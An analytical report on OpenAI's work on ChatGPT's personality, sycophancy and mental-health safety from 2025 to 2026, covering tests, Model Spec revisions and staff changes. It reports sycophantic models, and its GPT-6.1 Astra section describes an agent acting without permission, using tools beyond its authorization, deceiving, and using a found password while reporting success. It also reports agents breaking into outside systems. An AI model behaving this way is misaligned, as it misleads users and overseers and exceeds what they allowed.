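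The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated graders, although they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o. If the August version of GPT-5 was already safer than GPT-4o, as other experts thought, the clinicians' comparison should have shown the larger improvement. They may have judged different conversations or applied stricter standards. The automated graders may also have been too generous, since OpenAI had trained the model with the same taxonomies it used to measure progress. GPT-5's sycophancy scores in August had a similar weakness, but this time OpenAI also had people grade some responses and published their findings. The clinicians were not fully independent, because members of the same network had helped define and write good responses.

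The choice of conversations also favored the new model. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but the resulting tests contain many of the old model's weaknesses and few that only the new one has. OpenAI warned that the error rates were not representative of ordinary use.

Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was good 71 to 77 percent of the time. Coin tosses would have produced 50 percent agreement, so the clinicians shared a standard, but a loose one. A score of 0.976 means that a grading model found that the responses nearly always followed OpenAI's rules, though clinicians might still have disapproved of some of those responses.

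A response could also pass without being kind. A curt referral to a hotline contains nothing that the policies disallow, so the scores could not show whether the model had become colder, which was the complaint about GPT-5 in August. The update may also have made the model slightly less accurate. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent and the hallucination rate rose from 49 to 52 percent. OpenAI did not say whether the training on sensitive conversations had caused these changes.

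Outside tests also found improvement, with some exceptions. In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI claimed more than 95 percent reliability in its own long-conversation test, which dealt with suicide and self-harm. The MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI reported its highest score on a similar subject, though the lab may have tested the version from before October 3.

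### What the 0.07 and 0.15 percent figures measured

OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15 percent had conversations that included explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 percent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

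With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* gives a total of roughly three million, the sum of the three. But OpenAI had noted that the groups overlap, so the true total would be lower.

The estimates are fragile because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 1,000 in a million users are in a crisis. A detector that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else will flag about 1,300 people, or 0.13 percent of users. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, the estimate rises to 0.18 percent, even though the number of people in a crisis is the same. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and said its estimates might change materially.

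These numbers are not diagnoses and do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. They also leave out vulnerable people who showed no signs that week. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population is prone to delusional thinking. That range estimates how many people might be susceptible, so it does not contradict the much smaller share with visible symptoms in one week.

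### Code Orange

OpenAI was already under pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing when it published these results. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 percent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

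Daily returns had also helped HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, win its A/B test in April. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That may be true, and a target for daily users does not require anyone to train a model to flatter, but a team choosing between two personalities will find it easier to defend the one that brings more people back.

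Personality may have mattered more to growth in 2025 than in earlier years. OpenAI employees told The Information, for *How OpenAI’s Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, that usage used to surge whenever the company made the underlying model smarter. Most people no longer seemed to care about such improvements, even as ChatGPT continued to attract users. If so, a more likable personality was one of the few remaining ways to make the product noticeably better.

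In mid-October, before OpenAI had published its test results, Sam Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend to people who wanted one. He also said adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. OpenAI planned to ask a new council of outside experts how this might affect users' well-being.

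The pressure increased in December, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind the chatbot. Some people also described a reorganization of teams around ChatGPT. The August merger fits that description, though the article does not mention it. Mark Chen rejected the account and said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment.

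### Eight personalities and a warmer default

On November 12, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it called warmer by default and more conversational. It also expanded the choice of personalities that it had promised after the April rollback. Users could already pick Cynic, Robot, Listener or Nerd. With the new model, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), they could choose from eight options, counting the default:

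- Default, for a balanced style
- Professional, for polished and precise answers
- Friendly, the former Listener, for a warm and chatty manner
- Candid, for direct but encouraging answers
- Quirky, for playfulness and imagination
- Efficient, the former Robot, for concise and plain answers
- Nerdy, for enthusiasm and exploration
- Cynical, which OpenAI left unchanged apart from the name

Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists Friendly and Efficient as new options, but they were older options renamed. OpenAI also began an experiment that let some users adjust how warm or concise ChatGPT was and how often it used emojis. VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5* quotes Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, as saying that "one default clearly can’t meet everyone’s needs". She said the options changed the style of the responses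 but not the model's capabilities.

Most people probably never open the settings, so the default still matters most. OpenAI illustrated the new tone with a user who has spilled coffee before a meeting and worries that everyone thought he was an idiot. GPT-5 replies that most people probably didn't, explains that we overestimate how much others notice, and recommends a stain remover. GPT-5.1 Thinking says flatly that they didn't, and adds that most people would have crumbled a bit and that his colleagues probably respected him for carrying on.

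The second answer is more comforting, but the model has no evidence of what the colleagues thought. The answer is warmer than the first, but also more confident and more complimentary, without better evidence for either. This hardly matters for a coffee stain, and one example is weak evidence about the model in general, but OpenAI chose this one to advertise the improvement.

GPT-5.1 also did slightly worse on safety tests for mental health and emotional reliance. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, notes that OpenAI reported this regression and that the gains between August and October had been much larger. "Glazes" is slang for flatters, and Altman had used it in April. Outsiders could not tell how serious the regression was. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what these benchmarks tested.

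GPT-5.2 followed in December, and OpenAI kept adjusting its tone. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt to make the default personality more conversational. On February 10, it released an update that made responses "more measured and grounded in tone". Altman said of the update, "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

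### New rules in the Model Spec

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on September 12, October 27 and December 18. In September it renamed the highest level of authority "Root" and placed it above the system level, which had previously been equal to it. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, whether by choosing a personality or by writing instructions. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on the default personality and added principles for agents, such as preferring reversible actions.

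The October revision added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", in which OpenAI tells the model to support people's connections with the wider world, even if they see it as a companion, and to avoid language that could isolate them or make them rely on it emotionally. Joanne Jang had raised a similar concern about attachment in June. Users can change the default tone but not this rule, so even a ChatGPT that a user has made chatty and affectionate should not encourage that user to withdraw from friends. The revision also extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, where the model should acknowledge a person's feelings without endorsing delusional beliefs.

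OpenAI published this text more than three weeks after releasing a model trained to behave in roughly this way, and said the changes made longstanding goals more explicit. So the revision mainly recorded a goal OpenAI was already training toward. Jason Wolfe says the document often changes this way.

The December revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the model should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek support offline, and treat them as neither small children nor adults. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. Applying these rules requires knowing which users are teenagers, and OpenAI was still in the early stages of introducing a model that predicts users' ages.

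### The retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13. This gave users 15 days' notice, whereas they had received none in August. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and it remained available to developers.

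OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o mainly because only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and because the company had built what people liked about it into newer models. It said feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Retiring old models would also let OpenAI concentrate on the ones most people used.

The 0.1 percent figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could choose it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, and most people used ChatGPT for free. If one user in twenty could select GPT-4o, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with access. That is still a small minority, so it does not change the company's basic argument.

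Some of that minority found the loss painful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were trying to recreate the model, and included a psychologist's explanation of why "feel-good hormones" make it hard to let go. OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users. Its announcement did not mention the lawsuits or the model's sycophancy.

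### Did OpenAI keep its promises of May 2025?

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before releasing them. Its release notes and system cards document such testing well for the August launch of GPT-5 but only partly for later releases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was already underway in April but needed to go faster. OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August, but the October addendum has none, although the update changed the default model's behavior toward vulnerable people. The new mental health test covers part of the same ground, since agreeing with a delusion is a form of sycophancy. WIRED reported in November that OpenAI claimed to have significantly reduced sycophancy in its latest update while keeping ChatGPT warm, but the announcement of GPT-5.1 contains no figure for this. In December, *Update to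 GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for its predecessors.

It is harder to tell whether a bad personality could now stop a release. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI confirms that its pre-launch safety review now includes the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, which is real progress since April. But running the tests doesn't mean a bad result would stop a launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 despite the regression. That didn't necessarily break the promise, because the May rule set no threshold and the new model may have scored well enough. OpenAI's release notes mention no model held back over its personality, though companies don't normally announce models they decide not to release. The notes do record that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a week-old version of o4-mini, a reasoning model, after automated monitoring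 found more content flags. OpenAI noticed that problem only after release, as it had with GPT-4o.

OpenAI's announcements from these months do not mention the alpha phase of early user testing that it had promised. The nearest thing is a switch, off by default, that let enterprise and education customers turn on GPT-5.1 during its first seven days. OpenAI was already releasing the model to everyone else, so the switch gave these customers time to adjust but did not give OpenAI an early warning. OpenAI also mentioned "early testing" of GPT-5.1 without saying who the testers were. It had promised an alpha phase only for some launches, so the lack of one does not prove that it broke its word.

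OpenAI's update notes became more informative. The April note had been vague about how GPT-4o's manner would change. In the note for October 3, OpenAI explained which behavior had changed, who had advised on it and how the router would now treat sensitive messages. In the January note, it even specified that it had changed the system prompt. OpenAI had also promised to list known limitations, but none of its notes on personality do so, and it published the October scores 24 days after the update. It also recorded some changes late. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem in its Standard and Light settings, and accidentally shortened the Extended setting as well. Both changes appear in an entry dated February 4.

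OpenAI had also promised better offline evaluations, and the new tests, with clinicians checking some responses, fit that description. Outsiders cannot verify whether it improved its A/B tests or gave more weight to vibe checks. Giving vibe checks more weight mattered most to the former Model Behavior researchers, whose objections the company had overruled in April.

### Who did the work

The October results appeared about two months after the merger, but public accounts credited teams other than Model Behavior. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* says that model policy, a safety research team under Andrea Vallone, led the October report and was one of the teams leading the work on distressed users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries credit Johannes Heidecke's safety systems group with the estimates of how many users were affected. WIRED also describes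 Model Behavior as a group that worked on responses to distressed users, so its former members may well have contributed. They now belonged to the group that does post-training, which was one of the steps in the update, but OpenAI did not say what any of them did.

Much of this work also predates the merger. Heidecke had shown colleagues his team's plans for vulnerable users in June, and OpenAI was already consulting specialists about emotional dependence when it released GPT-5 in early August. The Raine lawsuit then gave the company another strong reason to act, and OpenAI afterward acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

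The effect of the merger cannot be isolated because OpenAI built no models under the old arrangement at the same time to compare with these. The company changed its training data, graders, safeguards and written rules within a few months, and any of those changes could have produced the October improvement. GPT-5.1 also became warmer and did worse on two safety tests while the personality researchers were in post-training, but Turley's growth target and the complaints from GPT-4o's users are at least as plausible as the merger as explanations.

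In October, the same month as the Code Orange, Vallone told colleagues that she was leaving. She wrote on LinkedIn that she had spent the past year working on how a model should respond to signs of emotional over-reliance or mental distress, a question "with almost no established precedents". Her team reported directly to Heidecke while OpenAI looked for a replacement.

In January 2026 Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she would report to Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and accused it of putting new products ahead of safety. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment, so it is unclear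 whether she agreed. The description fits her position in October 2025, when her team was teaching ChatGPT to discourage emotional reliance and the head of the product wanted more people to use it every day.

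## March to December 2026: who left and where personality work sits now

Max Schwarzer, who managed the former Model Behavior researchers after they joined post-training, left OpenAI for Anthropic in early March 2026. Joanne Jang, who had founded the Model Behavior team, left about a month later. A few job advertisements are the main public evidence of where the work went after that.

### The two departures

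In a post on X, which appears in exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), Schwarzer said he had been thinking about returning to technical research for some time and wanted to get "back into the weeds" of reinforcement learning. He said many of the people he most trusted had already gone to Anthropic, and that he admired its talent, research taste and values. He added that his colleagues at OpenAI were set up to succeed without him. None of his stated reasons for leaving concerned ChatGPT's personality or how OpenAI had organized the work on it.

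Jang announced on April 7 that she was leaving OpenAI after four and a half years. According to the Indian news outlet Zee News, she wrote that the company had grown so fast that she felt she had worked at three different companies. She praised colleagues who took risks in areas such as model design, and hoped the company would keep experimenting. 鉅亨網 reports that if people remembered only one thing about her, she wanted it to be that she had brought frog memes and pink fonts to OpenAI. Neither outlet quotes a reason for her departure.

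There is little to support 鉅亨網's suggestion that Jang's exit may mark the end of an era in which personality drove AI design, or its speculation about whether OpenAI's products will become colder. She had already been away from the team for seven months, during which OpenAI made ChatGPT's default manner warmer in November, more conversational in January and more measured in February.

She was still general manager of OAI Labs, the unit she had started to prototype new ways of working with AI. There appears to be no public record of anything the unit built under her or whether it continued after she left. Seven months is a short time to develop research prototypes, and companies often keep them private, so the lack of a public product does not show that the unit failed.

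### How post-training chose what went into a model

OpenAI does not appear to have announced who succeeded Schwarzer as head of post-training. Shortly after the release of GPT-5.5, Yann Dubois, who co-leads a group there called Post-training Frontiers, described in a podcast interview with Matt Turck how part of the organization worked. The Transcript Desk published the interview as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*.

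Dubois said specialist teams each try to improve the model for particular uses. His group decides which of their improvements go into the final training run, then carries out the run. A release might include work from only half the teams, with the other half's work going into the next model. His group also works on abilities that affect every use, such as following instructions, remembering earlier conversations and deciding how long to think.

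Nobody has shown that Model Behavior had the kind of authority over training that comes with choosing what goes into the final run. It is unclear whether personality work goes through the same selection. If it does, the personality researchers would have to persuade Dubois's group to include, for example, a new reward for candor, possibly over an improvement in coding.

A group with this role could catch a fault like the one in April 2025, when changes that looked good separately made GPT-4o flatter people once OpenAI combined them. Dubois said his group lets other teams run experiments on something representative of the final model. He also called it a "smoothing function" because it keeps the model's behavior consistent across subjects. But the group would notice flattery only if somebody tested for it. It probably wasn't created to remedy the April failure, since Turck credits Dubois's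 team with work on o3, a reasoning model older than GPT-5.

Dubois also said that staff get very excited about any model that looks good early on, then start to doubt it, and that their mood at its release often depends on where they are in this cycle. He was describing enthusiasm across the company, not experienced testers' judgment, but the same swings could affect a vibe check. Testers who tried a model several times over a few weeks would give a more reliable opinion than those who tried it once.

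OpenAI's early reasoning models learned mainly from tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems. By 2026, according to Dubois, the company was using similar methods to train models to be useful in messier real-world work. A marketing plan has no single correct answer, so a person or another model has to judge it, which brings back the risk of rewarding flattery.

### Two advertisements for personality researchers

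An undated job advertisement online in August 2026 is the clearest sign that OpenAI still had a group with a name like the old one. OpenAI was seeking researchers for a "Personality & Model Behavior" team within the larger Personal AGI team, and listed the job under post-training. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Another OpenAI advertisement, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, was online in September and described personality work on agents, including those in Codex, the company's coding product.

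| | Personality & Model Behavior | Agent Post-training Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Place in OpenAI | Personal AGI team, under post-training | Agent Post-Training team, listed under Agents |
| Products | ChatGPT and other OpenAI products | Agents in ChatGPT, Codex and the API |
| Main subject | Emotional intelligence and how individual users want ChatGPT to behave | What makes an agent a good collaborator |
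| Methods | Synthetic data, reward models, reinforcement learning and evaluations | Evaluations, graders, preference data, rewards and changes to earlier stages of training |

The first team was mainly interested in personalization. OpenAI wanted models that "feel uniquely tailored to each user", whereas much of the trouble in 2025 had come from changing a single default for everyone. Personalization could help with complaints like those about GPT-5, because one person could have a chatty ChatGPT and another a terse one. But personalization also gives a model more information about what each person likes to hear, which makes flattery easier.

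The agent team defined personality to include not only tone but also understanding what a user is trying to accomplish, asking useful questions, disagreeing honestly and knowing when to take the initiative. An agent that is too eager to please may start carrying out a bad plan that an equally eager chatbot might only praise.

Both advertisements asked for technical skills. In 2025 OpenAI had described Model Behavior as a small team that included researchers, designers and "expert tastemakers". The agent team still wanted people with "strong taste for model behavior", but expected them to turn qualitative judgments into evaluations, graders and changes in training. A researcher in this job could have built the sycophancy evaluation that OpenAI lacked in April 2025 and used it in training.

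The researcher in the agent advertisement would also study explicit and implicit signals from users to find out which behaviors lead to trust, satisfaction, "continued use" and successful outcomes. HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, had done well on signals like these. Studying them is sensible because a company needs to know what people value, but rewarding them directly could produce another flattering model. OpenAI noted in March 2026 that the Model Spec commits it to optimizing responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", so somebody at OpenAI has to decide which use benefits people.

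These advertisements show what kind of work OpenAI was hiring for, but they are weak evidence of how it organized its teams. Companies rename teams, and they write job descriptions to attract applicants. OpenAI was still advertising for the Model Behavior team in the month of the memo about the merger. The advertisements also don't identify anyone already on these teams, so the Personality & Model Behavior team may have included most of the 14 researchers from 2025 or none of them.

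If the advertisements are roughly accurate, OpenAI had at least two groups working on personality in 2026, and both helped train the models. Neither advertisement mentions approving a release. The agent team's researchers would own projects from the first sign of a fault "through experimentation, training, evaluation, and launch", but that probably means taking a fix into a product rather than having the power to hold the product back.

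### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026, Mark Chen moved OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

Chen gave much the same reason for the merger as he had for moving Model Behavior. In a memo to staff quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, he wrote that safety work should be part of developing new models and should have an earlier role in decisions about them. According to WIRED, he also told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. Shorter cycles are a practical argument for the merger, because if a safety team sees a model only at the end of a cycle, it has little time to find a problem and the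 trainers have little time to fix it.

Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader for the second time in less than two years.

The critics' argument is stronger here than it was for Model Behavior. A failed safety evaluation could stop a launch, unlike an objection from Model Behavior, and safety staff might become reluctant to use that power. On the other hand, Chen mentioned launch decisions in 2026, while the published accounts of his 2025 memo mention only bringing the team's work closer to core model development.

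By the end of July, several people who had shaped ChatGPT's manner in 2025 had left or were leaving. Besides Jang, Schwarzer and Heidecke, they included Andrea Vallone, who had led the work on distressed users. Platformer reported that Fidji Simo, who had defended offering several personalities, was giving up her executive job because of illness and would become an adviser. Chen, who was responsible for both reorganizations, was still chief research officer. Most of the people who had dealt with the complaints about GPT-4o and GPT-5 were therefore not there to explain their reasoning to newer colleagues.

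### Measuring behavior in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests covering as many of the spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The company reported that newer models followed the spec better than older ones. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI judged older models by rules it wrote after training them, but it considered this effect small.

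After the April failure, OpenAI had promised better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, and this was a substantial step toward keeping that promise. It let outsiders see how the company turned its principles into test questions.

A broad test with few examples of each rule can easily miss an occasional fault. Suppose a model flatters users in 5 percent of the conversations where flattery is tempting. If five examples test the relevant rule, the model has a 77 percent chance (0.95^5) of passing all of them. A test with 1,000 such examples would find about 50 failures. OpenAI said it also had more targeted tests for truthfulness and sycophancy, and for personality and style, but it gave no scores for them in its March account.

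Sycophancy was still a problem in outside tests, where GPT-6 Astra failed more than a quarter of Pulipaka and colleagues' scenarios under an ordinary system prompt. GPT-5 had done far better on OpenAI's own test in 2025, but the two results are not directly comparable because the researchers designed their scenarios to put a model under pressure and used different scoring rules. Running both models through the same conversations would be a better test of whether sycophancy had grown.

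OpenAI also explained why its models may not follow the spec even when staff agree on what it requires. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach behavior that breaks it, and no training covers every situation. A model may also give the right answer in training for the wrong reason. For example, it might learn to criticize business plans because the users who sent them usually asked for criticism. It could then praise a bad plan from someone who sounded proud of it.

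### A Model Spec with less about style

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on August 18 and again on October 29. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the August version clarified how the model should deal with teenagers and added a section on its capabilities and limits.

The October revision changed much more of the document. OpenAI organized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models increasingly take consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The revised Spec also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

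OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style. It argued that the right way to respond depends on a person's language, culture and individual preferences, and that users' feedback and the context of a conversation are the evidence of those preferences. The advertisement for personality researchers described a similar plan to learn how each user wants ChatGPT to behave.

The company kept a firmer rule for objectivity. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what a person would like to hear. In one new example, a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision limiting federal agencies' power. The good reply gives both supporters' and critics' arguments, while the bad one opens by blaming the court's conservative majority for making the agencies' jobs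 harder.

The distinction is reasonable, but it will be hard to apply when a user wants praise. If the user likes encouragement and reacts badly to criticism, an encouraging tone is a matter of style, but leaving out a serious flaw in their work is dishonest. A model that learns from the user's reactions has to learn to be encouraging without also learning to leave out flaws. This problem will come up more often as OpenAI personalizes ChatGPT further.

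In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz disputed that the removed text was about style. The old spec had sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and he objected that loving humanity is not a stylistic preference. He said both sections had user-level authority. If so, OpenAI had ranked them with truthfulness and objectivity, above ordinary guidance on tone, which supports his objection. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases, but he thought the new spec was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

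The shorter guidance also makes ChatGPT's manner harder to judge from outside. Sam Altman said in 2024 that the spec would help people tell a bug from a decision. In February 2025, a user who found ChatGPT too chatty could check it against a published description of the default style. After October 2026, the published guidance was much less useful for this, because more of ChatGPT's manner depended on what the model had learned in training and inferred about the user. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised document, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported, and said it was exploring new ways to train them on the five values.

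### GPT-6.1 Astra and the power to stop a launch

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

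The model sometimes kept working on a task without asking permission, and used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had become less likely to stop before finishing a job, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain as saying that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

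For example, a manager might ask an agent to update a sales report using a database the agent cannot open. One agent might give up at the first error message, while another might use a colleague's password it found in a shared folder and report that the work is done. The manager would probably want the agent to look for another permitted source and then ask for access. If the training reward depends only on whether the report is complete, the agent that used the password gets the full reward and one that stopped to ask gets none. Rewarding agents for staying within bounds would help, but if that reward is too strong, they may ask permission for every small step or give up too easily.

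The cancellation shows that behavior could stop a launch at OpenAI. The company gave up a planned release shortly before its annual developer conference, even though GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing tasks. After the April failure, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a model, and it did so here.

The reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release is much weaker evidence that a bad personality could stop a release. OpenAI had also promised to block releases based on testers' impressions when the measurements looked good, as they had for HH. Astra's measurements were bad, so no one had to decide whether a few employees' unease should outweigh good scores. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes poor results on tests of how well the model followed instructions.

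OpenAI also had unusual reasons for caution that autumn. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into Australia's public health insurance system. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had also targeted websites of two US government agencies. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. In these circumstances, releasing an agent that tended to exceed its permissions would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI might have been much less worried about releasing a chatbot that flattered users too much.

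The reports attribute the decision to the company without naming the person or committee who made it. Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't show that the head of safety systems made it. The cancellation came about two months after the safety teams had moved under a research leader, so it is weak evidence against the fear that the merger would leave nobody able to block a product. But Altman or another executive may have made the choice, and the problem may have been too serious for anyone to argue for a launch.

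OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, train the model with rewards for the correct behavior, and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. These steps suggest OpenAI thought post-training caused much of the problem.

The October Model Spec dealt with some of the same behavior. OpenAI added guidance on supporting human oversight and clarified when an agent is authorized to act. It also told the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. OpenAI lowered the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, so users could explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted that change, which gives people more control over their agents but depends more on them understanding what they have allowed.

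In November, OpenAI began letting outsiders assess its work from inside the company. The first assessors were Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which examined alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If they and OpenAI treat sycophancy as part of alignment, the assessors could give OpenAI's fixes for it the independent check that Georgetown Law found missing in 2025.
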